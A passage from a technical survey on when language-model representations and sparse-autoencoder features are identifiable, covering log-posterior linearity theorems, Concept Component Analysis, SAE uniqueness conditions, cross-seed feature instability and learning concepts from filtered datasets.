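Nielsen and colleagues found substantial differences of this kind between image classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The problem may be milder for language models, because the construction relies on near-certain predictions and the next token is often uncertain. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, tens of thousands of tokens are very unlikely at every position. Nielsen and colleagues also defined a distance based on log-probabilities for which closeness does imply similar representations.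 If two models are less than ε apart, their measure of dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the dimension of the representations. For the smallest GPT-2, this bound is 1,536ε. In synthetic tests, wider networks came closer together on both measures.

### From predictions to concepts

None of these results mentions the writer. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, add one, in the form of discrete concepts c = (c¹, …, cᵐ) that generate both the text so far and the next token:

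p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

The concepts may influence one another in any pattern without loops, and the text need not reveal all of them. But once the concepts are fixed, the text so far must give no further information about the next token. This independence assumption is strong unless "concepts" covers everything that links a context to its continuation, including spelling habits and half-finished quotations.

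Their theorem is that next-token training leads to activations of the form

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

where the bracket is a list with one entry for every combination of concept values. The entries are log-posteriors, which measure how strongly the text so far supports each combination. On this result, an activation doesn't contain the tense of a passage so much as the evidence about its tense.

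The argument starts from Bayes' rule. For any combination c that is possible given x and y,

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y)

Liu and colleagues average both sides over p(c | y), the distribution of concepts given the token alone. The first term becomes a weighted sum of log-posteriors, with weights that depend only on the token. The second term no longer depends on the text. They then subtract one token's equation from another's and invert a matrix, as Roeder and colleagues do. This gives the theorem plus a remainder from the third term, so the result depends on this remainder cancelling between tokens.

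Suppose, for example, that tense is the only concept, and that "was" occurs only in past-tense passages and "is" only in present-tense ones. The log-odds of "was" against "is" then equal the log-odds of past against present, so the relation is exactly linear. Now suppose each word appears in the other tense 10 per cent of the time. A text that makes the past tense 90 per cent likely has log-odds of 2.2 for the tense and 1.5 for the words, and one that makes it 99 per cent likely has log-odds of 4.6 and 2.1. The relation is no longer linear, because the log-odds for the words never exceed 2.2, however certain the tense becomes.

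Liu and colleagues control the remainder with three assumptions in addition to diversity:

- The text and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- The tokens used in the derivation barely differ in p(c | y), so none of them points strongly to particular concepts.
- For any two of these tokens, log p(c | x, y) differs by at most a small amount δ.

They regard these conditions as mild because a given token usually depends on only a few concepts. The condition on δ looks more demanding when it applies to every combination of concepts, as it does in their proof. By Bayes' rule, it then means that the odds between two of the chosen tokens are nearly the same whichever concepts hold. "Was" and "is" violate this condition, while two words that reveal almost nothing about tense satisfy it. But the chosen tokens also have to span the whole activation space. If their odds hardly change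 with the concepts, the activations computed from those odds will hardly change either.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on p(c | y) is hard to verify in practice and suggest that a more general condition might replace it. For now, the theorem is probably more useful for explaining why log-posteriors could appear linearly in activations than for proving that they do in any particular model.

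It offers a single explanation for several separate observations. If two texts differ only in one yes-or-no concept, the difference between their activations should point in a fixed direction for that concept, and its length should depend on how certain the texts make the concept's value. This would explain why the difference between "man" and "woman" resembles the difference between "king" and "queen", why adding such a difference steers a model, and why linear probes work.

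### Tests on simulated data and language models

In simulations, Liu and colleagues generated data from three to eight binary latents and trained small networks to predict one observed variable from the others. Linear classifiers recovered the latents from the networks' activations. The classifiers' accuracy rose as the observations determined the latents more fully, in line with the theorem, and they also recovered the latents across different causal graphs.

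Nobody knows the full set of latents behind real text, so the tests on language models are indirect. They use 27 concepts from Kiho Park and colleagues, each with 4 to 228 word pairs, such as "accept" and "accepted", "actor" and "actress", or "April" and "avril". For each concept, Liu and colleagues computed a direction from the differences within pairs and trained a linear classifier on the same words. They then multiplied the matrix of directions by the matrix of classifier weights. If each classifier responds only to its own concept, the product should resemble the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. The product approximately matched this pattern in models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families.

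This is fairly weak support for the theorem. The directions came from the same pairs that the classifiers were trained on, so some agreement on the diagonal is expected. Small values off the diagonal aren't surprising on their own, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of one of the Llama models, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value. The test suggests that these concepts are linearly separable, which is also compatible with the account by Marconato and colleagues, which has no latent variables.

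Liu and colleagues used the same classifiers to evaluate sparse autoencoders. They trained four kinds of SAE, with 32,768 features each, on the last layer of three Pythia models. They then matched features to concepts and measured how well each feature correlated with the classifier's estimate for its concept. The average correlation was below 0.8 for every kind. Searching 32,768 features for a match favours high correlations, so the scores may be inflated for all four. Their own variant performed best. It lets part of the code be low-rank instead of sparse, to allow for dependence among concepts.

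### Concept Component Analysis

If activations are linear mixtures of log-posteriors, it should be possible to unmix them. *Concept Component Analysis* (ConCA; Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this. It starts from a stronger version of the theorem, in which the activation is a mixture of the log-posteriors of single concepts instead of whole combinations. For 27 yes-or-no concepts, this reduces the number of log-posteriors in the mixture from about 134 million to 54. The stronger version requires the text so far to settle almost every concept without help from the next token. That is plausible for the language of a passage after a few words, but much less so for its sentiment after the first sentence.

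Moving from combinations to single concepts also requires the log-posterior of a combination to split into a sum. In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues justified this split by showing that the KL divergence between the joint posterior and the product of the separate posteriors goes to zero as the text becomes more decisive. This runs into the difficulty that Nielsen and colleagues described, because a small KL divergence can leave a large gap between the logarithms. Suppose a passage has a 99 per cent chance of being present-tense and positive and a 1 per cent chance of being past-tense and negative. The KL divergence is only 0.06, but the log-probability of "past and negative" is −4.6, while the separate log-probabilities of "past" and "negative" add up to −9.2. If the 1 per cent shrinks to 0.01 per cent, the divergence falls to about 0.001 and the gap between the logarithms doubles.

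ConCA itself is an autoencoder with a linear decoder and an encoder that is linear apart from a normalisation step. Ordinary SAE encoders contain a nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero, but the theory gives no reason for one. Training minimises

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² + α·S(g(ẑ))

where f̂(x) is the reconstruction, ẑ holds the estimated log-posteriors, S is a sparsity penalty and α is its weight. The function g is a smooth stand-in for the exponential, which turns log-probabilities back into something like probabilities. It is there because a log-probability of 0 means certainty. The usual SAE penalty pulls values towards 0, so applied directly to ẑ it would push every concept towards being present. Nothing in the loss forces ẑ to consist of log-probabilities, however, so the interpretation of its entries rests on the theorem.

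Liu and colleagues tested ConCA on three Pythia models and on small models from the Gemma and Qwen families, using the same 27 concepts. The best version of ConCA reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the SAEs. The comparison somewhat favors ConCA, because the evaluation measure comes from the same theory as the method and SAEs were not designed to recover log-posteriors.

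The downstream tests avoid this problem. On 113 classification datasets with between 4 and 128 training examples, ConCA features often gave better classifiers than SAE features, but the differences weren't statistically significant. On eight datasets where the test data differed from the training data, for example through translation or randomly inserted letters, ConCA did better in nearly every case. These results are encouraging but limited evidence.

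### What a linear relation leaves open

Even a perfect version of these theorems would identify the log-posteriors only up to an affine map, and not even that if there are more log-posteriors than activation entries. In both cases, a single coordinate of the activation can still mix evidence about several concepts. Liu and colleagues call the unmixing problem "inherently ill-posed" for this reason, and rely on sparsity to choose among the solutions.

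Linear probes and steering vectors still work after linear mixing of the activations if they are transformed to match. Suppose two models make the same predictions and an invertible matrix A maps the first model's activations to the second's. If a probe with weights w reads a concept from the first model's activations, a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw reads it equally well from the second's, and a steering vector v becomes Av. But linear mixing can change the angles between directions. For example, the map that leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns a right angle into a 45-degree angle. Researchers sometimes treat a low cosine similarity between two directions as a sign that a model represents two concepts separately, but the corresponding directions in another model with exactly the same outputs could have a high cosine similarity.

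Labels also avoid the problem of mixing. Someone looking for tense can collect pairs of sentences that differ in tense and use them to find its direction, regardless of the other coordinates. Discovering concepts that nobody has named requires a further assumption, such as sparsity, or data in which concepts vary enough to tell them apart, as in the work of Rajendran and colleagues on concepts as affine subspaces.

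The choice of concepts is also ambiguous, for reasons unrelated to linear maps. Take two yes-or-no concepts, past tense and positive sentiment. Replace sentiment with a new variable, "match", which is true only of passages that are past and positive or present and negative. Tense and match together determine sentiment, so the new pair has the same four combinations as the old one under different names. The 2025 theorem's conditions on concepts all concern whole combinations, and the theorem allows any dependence between concepts. It therefore holds for tense and match whenever it holds for tense and sentiment. The paper's title is a question about whether next-token prediction is enough to learn "human-interpretable concepts", but the proof does not use interpretability.

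### If there are no true concepts

A sceptic could extend the last example and deny that there is any fact about which variables generated a text. On this view, tense and sentiment are linguists' descriptions, and a different set of variables might describe the text equally well. CRL theorems about recovering the true latents would then not apply, because there would be no true latents to recover.

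Joshi and colleagues accept much of this but propose another way to read the theorems. They borrow the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance", meaning what an environment makes possible for a particular agent. Their example is two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, what an interpreter can find in a model depends on the available interactions, which include the texts at hand, the interventions and the assumptions built into a method. On this reading, a theorem's "ground-truth" variables are reference points for stating which distinctions those interactions can reveal, and two representations that behave alike under all the available interactions count as the same.

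On this reading, an assumption about how the data arose specifies which features are interesting. Independent component analysis (ICA) picks out coordinates that are as independent as possible, and interventional methods pick out those that respond to interventions. Joshi and colleagues observe that linear ICA doesn't need latent variables, because one can define it as a search for maximally independent projections of the data.

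The results of Roeder and colleagues and of Marconato and colleagues are stated without reference to true concepts, so they apply even if text has none. The uniqueness theorems for latent variables mostly apply in that case too. Their proofs typically show that a simple map connects any two solutions that satisfy the assumptions, and neither solution has to be the real one.

The affordance reading can't guarantee that such a solution exists. If no set of variables meets a theorem's conditions, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to anything. An interpreter can check some conditions on the fitted coordinates, such as whether they are independent in each context. But coordinates can pass this check without being causes, because independent components always exist when the mixing function is flexible enough, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed.

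The reply changes what the theorems mean. The claim that the model has recovered the writer's sentiment becomes the claim that, given certain texts and interventions, every representation that fits will agree on a certain coordinate. This claim is weaker, but researchers have some hope of supporting it. However, they can no longer score a method against true latents, as they usually do, and two teams with different tools could correctly report different variables for the same model.

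Whether tense and sentiment or tense and match give the simpler description depends on which changes an interpreter can observe. If the interpreter can change a passage's tense without changing its sentiment, that edit changes one variable in the first description and two in the second, which is a reason to prefer the first. But if the interpreter has only pairs of passages in which tense and sentiment flip together, match never changes within a pair, so the second description is simpler.

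## Sparsity as an assumption: when sparse autoencoders recover unique features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation as x ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and z is the sparse code. Finding D and z from x alone is an old statistical problem called dictionary learning. For any invertible matrix R, the dictionary DR and code R⁻¹z fit x equally well, but sparsity excludes most of these alternatives because R⁻¹z usually has many non-zero entries even if z has few. At best, D and z are unique up to permutation and scaling, which affect neither the fit nor the sparsity.

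### When a sparse description is unique

Suppose we know the dictionary D, and each code has at most k non-zero entries. If two codes z and z′ give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so if every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent, the difference must be zero and the codes are the same. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) state this classical condition as the requirement that the "spark" of D, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, exceeds 2k.

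Recovering the dictionary as well requires the directions to occur in varied combinations. If directions 1 and 2 always occur together, the inputs that use them fill a plane, and any other pair of directions in that plane fits equally well. If direction 1 sometimes occurs with 2 and sometimes with 3, the inputs fill two planes, and direction 1 lies along the line where they meet. Zhou and Klindt credit a 2015 paper by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer with extending the uniqueness results from codes to learned dictionaries.

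A small example shows both parts. Take three directions of length one in the plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, 0.87)

In a dictionary of three directions, d₁, d₂ and d₃, any two can be linearly independent even though d₂ = d₁ + d₃. If each input uses only one direction, then k = 1, and the condition that any 2k directions are linearly independent holds. The data lie on three lines through the origin, and we can see the dictionary's directions in a plot. If no input uses d₃, its line is missing and we can't recover d₃.

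If each input uses two directions at a time, the condition fails. The point (1.5, 0.87) equals d₁ + d₂, but also 2d₁ + d₃ and 2d₂ − d₃. The data fill the plane, and any three directions can reproduce every point using two at a time, as long as no two are parallel. Most SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, which would rule out 2d₂ − d₃ and confine the data to the wedge between 0 and 120 degrees. But the middle direction could still be anywhere in the wedge. The density of the points might help distinguish between dictionaries, but using density requires an assumption about how the coefficients are distributed, as in independent component analysis.

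The condition is impossible to check for a real SAE. With 4,096 directions and 40 active at a time, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 columns. Independence is also too weak when the reconstruction is imperfect. Two directions one degree apart are independent, but moving the activation by 0.01 can change each of their coefficients by 0.57. Theorists therefore often use a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property:

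(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This condition must hold for every sufficiently sparse z, so that no such code shrinks to nearly zero when decoded. In the example, any two of the directions satisfy it with δ = 0.5. All three together satisfy it only with δ = 1, because the code (1, −1, 1) decodes to zero, and δ = 1 does not rule that out.

### A theorem for sparse autoencoders

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt this theory to SAEs. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two independent training runs, given unlimited data, agree up to the order and sign of the directions:

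‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

Here f and f′ are the encoders, D and D′ are the dictionaries, and Π is a permutation matrix that may also flip signs. There is no scaling ambiguity because every dictionary direction has length one. The definition requires runs to agree with each other (statistical identifiability), but it doesn't require their features to match true concepts.

The definition covers codes as well as dictionaries because two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still encode an input differently. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, a second encoder can match the first one's accuracy while activating different directions. With the three-direction dictionary, for example, one SAE could encode (1.5, 0.87) as d₁ + d₂ and another could encode it as 2d₁ + d₃.

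They see three obstacles in the now common TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero:

- It allows only positive coefficients, so its dictionary often contains both a direction and its near-opposite, and such a pair is almost linearly dependent.
- Nobody knows whether training produces dictionaries with unique codes.
- The encoder is a single linear map followed by a cut-off, which may be too simple to find the best sparse code even for a known dictionary.

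Their theorem replaces the uncheckable condition on all sets of 2k columns with a condition on the sets that occur in the data. Both SAEs have to satisfy six assumptions:

- **A1.** The restricted isometry property holds, with δ below 1, for the combined active directions of any two inputs.
- **A2.** For every direction, some pair of inputs shares that direction and no other. For any two directions, some pair of inputs uses one each and has no direction in common.
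- **A3.** The reconstruction error stays below a small bound on every input.
- **A4.** Among inputs that activate the same k directions, the coefficients vary in all k dimensions.
- **A5.** The activations have bounded length.
- **A6.** The coefficients are the least-squares best for the active directions.

The two dictionaries and the two sets of codes then agree up to order and sign, and any remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The proof generalises the argument about planes. Each set of k active directions spans a subspace. If both SAEs reconstruct the data closely, their subspaces nearly coincide. By A2, every direction lies along the intersection of two subspaces, so the directions nearly coincide too.

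After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the main parts of the argument into the proof-checking language Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original A4 was too weak. It guaranteed a varied batch of inputs for each patch, but the second SAE might have divided that batch among several of its own patches, so they strengthened A4. The Lean proof also showed that A6 and the second half of A2 are unnecessary.

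A3 is probably the hardest assumption to meet. With k = 40 and activations of length one, the theorem's formula allows an error of at most about 0.007, even if every other quantity is as favourable as possible. The paper's most accurate language-model SAE had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.38. The theorem therefore suggests what might make SAEs more stable, but it doesn't guarantee that these SAEs are stable.

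### Changing the training

Nelson and colleagues made one change for each obstacle. They kept the k entries with the largest absolute values, so coefficients could be negative. They added a penalty that pushes the directions most likely to interact on an input towards orthogonality. They also replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps.

On synthetic data with a known random dictionary, code agreement between two SAEs was 0.11 for TopK and 0.997 with all three changes. Code agreement is the number of directions active in both SAEs, after matching, divided by the number active in either. The comparison disadvantages TopK because the synthetic coefficients were often negative.

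The results for the language model Pythia-160M were less tidy:

| SAE | Squared error | Code overlap | Average similarity of matched directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| … plus orthogonality penalty | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| … plus five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

With 40 active directions, an overlap of 0.40 means that two runs agree on about 23 of them, and 0.63 means about 31. Allowing negative coefficients produced the whole improvement. The penalty lowered the overlap, although it helped on activations from an image model. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstructions, but its runs agreed least, the opposite of what the theorem would lead us to hope for. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the main remaining problem is optimisation, with different runs ending in different imperfect solutions.

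### Other routes to unique features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow for an unknown number of features. A larger dictionary can always split a feature into pieces, for example "legal text" into "contracts" and "court rulings". So they count a feature as identified if every alternative dictionary contains either that feature or a group of directions that add up to it. They prove that this holds if each input contains only a few features, all with non-negative coefficients, and the features are nearly orthogonal. They also assume that each feature is reasonably strong when present and rarely occurs with any other particular feature.

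The last requirement is hard to meet in language. With n features, the share of a feature's occurrences that coincide with any one other feature must be well below 1/√n, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 features. But the "dog" feature is present in 100 per cent of the occurrences of "labrador".

Even if the right dictionary is unique, training might not find it. Chen and colleagues also prove recovery for a training algorithm, which they believe is the first such proof for SAEs. The algorithm adjusts each SAE neuron's bias, a constant that sets the threshold for activation, to control how often the neuron is active. They analyse a simplified version in which the biases are fixed, the true features are random vectors, and each neuron learns independently of the others. In this version, with high probability, at least one neuron aligns with each feature after a few steps.

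They estimate that the SAE must be very large, with about a million neurons per feature if each input contains three equally strong features and each neuron is active on 1 per cent of inputs. In their simulations, however, at most three neurons per feature were enough, because training neurons together keeps them from learning the same thing.

They then tried the full algorithm on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, using SAEs with 66,000 neurons and three random seeds. The algorithm gave more consistent features than TopK, but the older L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, gave even more consistent features in three of four comparisons. The comparisons covered only the 0.3 or 0.05 per cent of neurons with the most extreme activations (roughly 200 or 33 neurons).

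Zhou and Klindt study when a classifier's own neurons each represent one latent variable, without an SAE. In their first setting, a label determines the distribution of several independent, non-negative latents. If the classifier has enough neurons, its best activations are a linear function of those latents, much as in the theorems on next-token prediction. To remove the remaining mixing, they assume exactly as many neurons as latents, non-negative activations with fixed variance, and an energy penalty on large activations.

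An example with two latents, each with mean 1 and variance 1, shows how these assumptions interact. A neuron that copies one latent has an average squared activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A neuron that computes (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of 1.41, so its average squared activation is 3. The energy penalty therefore favours the neuron that copies one latent. If activations could be negative, a neuron that computes (z₁ − z₂)/√2 would have a lower average squared activation than either, at 1. In simulations with ten seeds, neurons lined up with single latents only when both the latents and the activations were non-negative.

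This result can't explain SAEs, whose purpose is to find more features than there are neurons. To cover that case, Zhou and Klindt assume that labels depend on sparse latents only through a compressed version of them. They prove that a trained classifier preserves the compression well enough to recover the latents, provided the compression's spark exceeds 2k. But this guarantee assumes the dictionary is known. In their simulations, supervised recovery was nearly perfect. When they had to learn the dictionary too, the average correlation with the true latents was about 0.86 with one active latent per input, and it fell considerably as more became active.

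### Which dictionary the sparsity penalty prefers

These theorems assume that the data have a suitable sparse structure. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes no such assumption and asks what the best dictionary looks like for any data, given an L1 penalty, non-negative coefficients and directions of length one.

Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" by perpendicular directions, and adds the two whenever a text mentions a labrador. With a dictionary of these two directions, the penalty for each labrador is 1 + 1 = 2. If a direction halfway between the two replaces "labrador", the penalty for each labrador falls to √2, or about 1.41, and the penalty for other dogs is still 1. The penalty therefore favours "labrador" and "any other dog" over the pair that the network uses.

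Dorrell derives a general condition that covers such cases. Let θ be the angle between the directions of features d and j, let zⱼ be the coefficient of j, which is zero on some inputs, and let z̄ⱼ be its average. In the best dictionary, −cos θ must lie within the range that

(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)/z̄ⱼ

covers on inputs where d is off. If the features are independent and sparse, this range usually runs from −1 to well above 1, so any angle is acceptable. But "labrador" is always zero when "dog" is off, so the only available value is −1. Then cos θ = 1, which makes the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary can't contain both "dog" and "labrador" as separate features.

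This explains two known odd behaviors of SAEs. In feature splitting, a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. In feature absorption, a broad feature is inactive on some inputs it should cover. For example, a feature for words starting with S may be inactive on "short" because "short" has its own feature. Dorrell also shows that splitting continues as the dictionary grows. In the three-direction example, the point d₁ + d₂ has a sparsity penalty of 2, but only 1.73 if it gets its own direction at 30 degrees. If the dictionary can be large enough, the best one has one direction for every ray of data.

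Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of 3,700 sufficiently active features violated it on the kind of web text that the SAE was trained on. English Wikipedia also produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For instance, a feature for French loan words was active across most of French Wikipedia, including every time a feature for "as" or "like" was active. A dictionary that is optimal and unique for one dataset may therefore not be optimal for another.

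The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the analysis ignores the limits of real encoders. The analysis is still a strong argument against reading SAE features directly as the network's variables. The uniqueness theorems avoid the labrador problem only because their assumptions rule it out. Chen and colleagues require features to co-occur rarely, and A1 requires the learned directions that occur together to be well separated.

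### Different seeds, different features

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests uniqueness by training two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the two SAEs' features one to one, maximising the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

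Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. With seven more seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs trained from different seeds on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared 30 per cent of their 131,000 features. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

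Unshared features can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for separating texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. The paired feature in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

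Xiangchen Song and colleagues responded in a 2025 position paper that interpretability research should prioritise feature consistency in SAEs. According to Nelson and colleagues, Song's group measured consistency by the similarity of matched directions and argued that TopK SAEs are fairly stable by this measure. This can be consistent with the 42 per cent figure, because the average similarity can be high even when many features fall below the 0.7 threshold. For example, if 60 per cent of features match at 0.97 and the other 40 per cent at 0.55, the average is 0.80.

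In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, training 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These figures seem to show more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose found, but the model, layer and dictionary size differ, and the matching rule ignores the encoder.

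More data didn't remove the unstable features, whose share levelled off at around 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. With an L1 penalty, the share was only 0.3 per cent, but that SAE explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features.

The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower frequency, and this still did much less harm to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing the stable ones. Someone who wants only the main structure of an activation can probably rely on the stable half.

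They propose a geometric explanation for the unstable features. In a synthetic dataset with 32 dimensions, they gave 80 features separate generic directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 on nearly every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the learned directions still reflected the shared plane. This is the earlier three-direction problem with 20 directions. In the terms used earlier, the features in the plane are identified up to a block, and the learned directions within the block depend on the seed.

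In GPT-2, unstable features likewise concentrate in a smaller subspace that recurs across seeds. Its effective dimension is about 450 to 500 out of 768, which is too large for this result to be as informative as the synthetic plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

SAEs trained from different seeds may also learn different features because training has many local optima, which is the explanation Paulo and Belrose give. The best dictionary might then be unique even though each run reaches a different, worse one. That would make little difference to someone using an SAE, because a unique optimum doesn't identify any features if nobody can find it.

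### Plausible explanations from random networks

Researchers often judge features by whether a language model can explain them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to SAEs trained on transformers with random weights and still finds features with plausible explanations. One likely reason is that a random network preserves information about its input tokens, though in scrambled form. A feature that responds to the word "percent" is then easy to explain, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned to compute.

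Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the exercise on a randomly initialised GPT-2 with the same architecture and SAE settings. Explanation scores could again be high, but the stable share of features fell sharply, whereas the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable share over a wide range of similarity thresholds. In this case, measuring consistency revealed a problem that was not visible in the explanation scores.

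The result supports Song and colleagues' proposal, since features that differ between equally good runs aren't identified. Suppose one SAE contains a feature that responds to deceptive text, and another with equal loss and sparsity divides the same text by topic. The training objective then gives no reason to prefer the first SAE's features, however convincing the examples of deceptive text are.

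But as the earlier example of principal component analysis showed, consistency doesn't show that a feature is meaningful. For example, starting every run from the same weights can make features more consistent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, and they suspect this helped another group find matching features across layers.

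The sparsity penalty can also produce the same distortion on every run. If replacing "dog" with "any dog except a labrador" always lowers the training loss, SAEs trained with many different seeds may learn that feature whether or not the network computes it. Training with more seeds can't reveal this error. Data in which the concepts change separately can, which is part of the motivation for training SAEs on differences between activations. Another way to detect it is to steer the model with the feature and check what else changes.

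## Variation as an assumption: learning concepts from changes in text and behaviour

Sparse autoencoders learn from one activation at a time, whereas some newer methods learn from changes. They do this because, when only one of two concepts changes, a description that mixes the concepts usually needs more parts than one that keeps them separate.

Two restaurant reviews can differ in sentiment, from negative to positive, and in topic, from food to service. If each unit of positive sentiment adds (1, 0) to a two-number activation and each unit of shift toward service adds (0, 1), then subtracting the first review's activation from the second's gives (a, b), where a is the change in sentiment and b is the change in topic. Whatever the two reviews have in common cancels. A researcher sees these differences for many pairs but doesn't know which directions represent which concepts.

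| How the pairs change | Where the differences lie | What is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Both concepts always change, by equal amounts | On one diagonal line | A single merged concept with direction (1, 1) |
| Both always change, by varying amounts | Across the plane | The plane, but not the axes |
| Sentiment sometimes changes alone, but topic never does | Across the plane, with extra points along the sentiment axis | The direction of sentiment and the amount of change in topic |
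| Each sometimes changes alone | Across the plane, with extra points along both axes | Both concepts, up to order, sign and scale |

In the second row, almost any choice of axes, including the correct one, needs two non-zero numbers for every pair, so sparsity can't distinguish the correct axes from the rest. Sparsity can distinguish them in the last row. If a third of the pairs change only sentiment, a third only topic and a third both, the correct axes need an average of 4/3 non-zero numbers per pair. The axes (1, 0) and (1, 1) need 5/3, because a change in topic alone takes two numbers.

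In the third row, sparsity picks out (1, 0), but (1, 1) works as well as (0, 1) for the second axis. With (1, 0) and (1, 1) as axes, the difference (a, b) becomes a − b units of the first and b units of the second. The second number is still the change in topic, but the first mixes both concepts. When steering, adding (1, 0) changes only sentiment, while adding (1, 1) changes both concepts. So the researcher could steer sentiment and measure topic, but couldn't reliably measure sentiment or steer topic.

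### Filtering texts by concept

Rajendran and colleagues proved an early result of this kind in 2024, using filtered datasets instead of pairs. They assume that the data are x = f(z), where z is a latent vector and f is any injective and differentiable function. A simple concept is a vector a, and its value for a given text is a·z. The texts with value b occupy a flat slice (an affine subspace) of the latent space, a·z = b. Richer concepts, like "small dark red object", combine several simple ones, such as size and redness.

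The method takes one base dataset and several filtered versions of it. Someone might go through the reviews and keep those that seem to have a sentiment of about 2. Because such judgements are noisy, a review is more likely to pass the filter the closer its true value is to the target b:

p_e(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(−(a·z − b)²/2σ²)

A filter on several concepts has one such factor for each. The method doesn't need to know which concepts each filter used. Comparing a filtered dataset with the base dataset gives

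log p_e(z) − log p(z) = −(a·z)²/2σ² + b(a·z)/σ² + constant

The base distribution p(z) cancels, and so does every latent variable that no filter uses. Rajendran and colleagues' method therefore needs far fewer datasets than classical CRL, which typically needs at least one intervention for every latent. If text has 1,000 latent variables and we want only 5 concepts, the method needs about 7 datasets instead of about 1,000. In general, it needs n + 2 datasets for n concepts, including the base one, while adapting the proof of Khemakhem and colleagues would require 2n + 1.

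The concept vectors must be linearly independent, and for any two concepts, some filter must use the first without the second. The target values must also vary enough that some combination of the log-ratios cancels all the squared terms and keeps every linear one. For example, a single sentiment filter shows only how far a review is from the target, and determining which side it is on requires a second filter with a different target. Under these conditions, the concept values are identifiable up to order, scale and a constant shift.

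If every filter on the reviews selects for sentiment and topic together, the squared terms always appear as sentiment² + topic². A rotation leaves that sum unchanged, so the axes can't be recovered, as in the second row of the table. A sentiment filter, a topic filter and a joint filter with different targets would be enough to recover them, making four datasets including the base one.

However, filtering differs from intervening. If most positive reviews are about food, keeping the positive ones also selects for food, whereas an intervention on sentiment would leave the topic unchanged. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024), the conference version of the paper, acknowledges that the approach "sacrifices causal semantics", but it works with data that are easier to collect and with concepts that nobody can manipulate, such as psychological traits.

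In simulations with two to four concepts and three to eight latents, a network learned to distinguish each filtered dataset from the base dataset. The concept values it recovered had an average MCC between 0.86 and 0.98.

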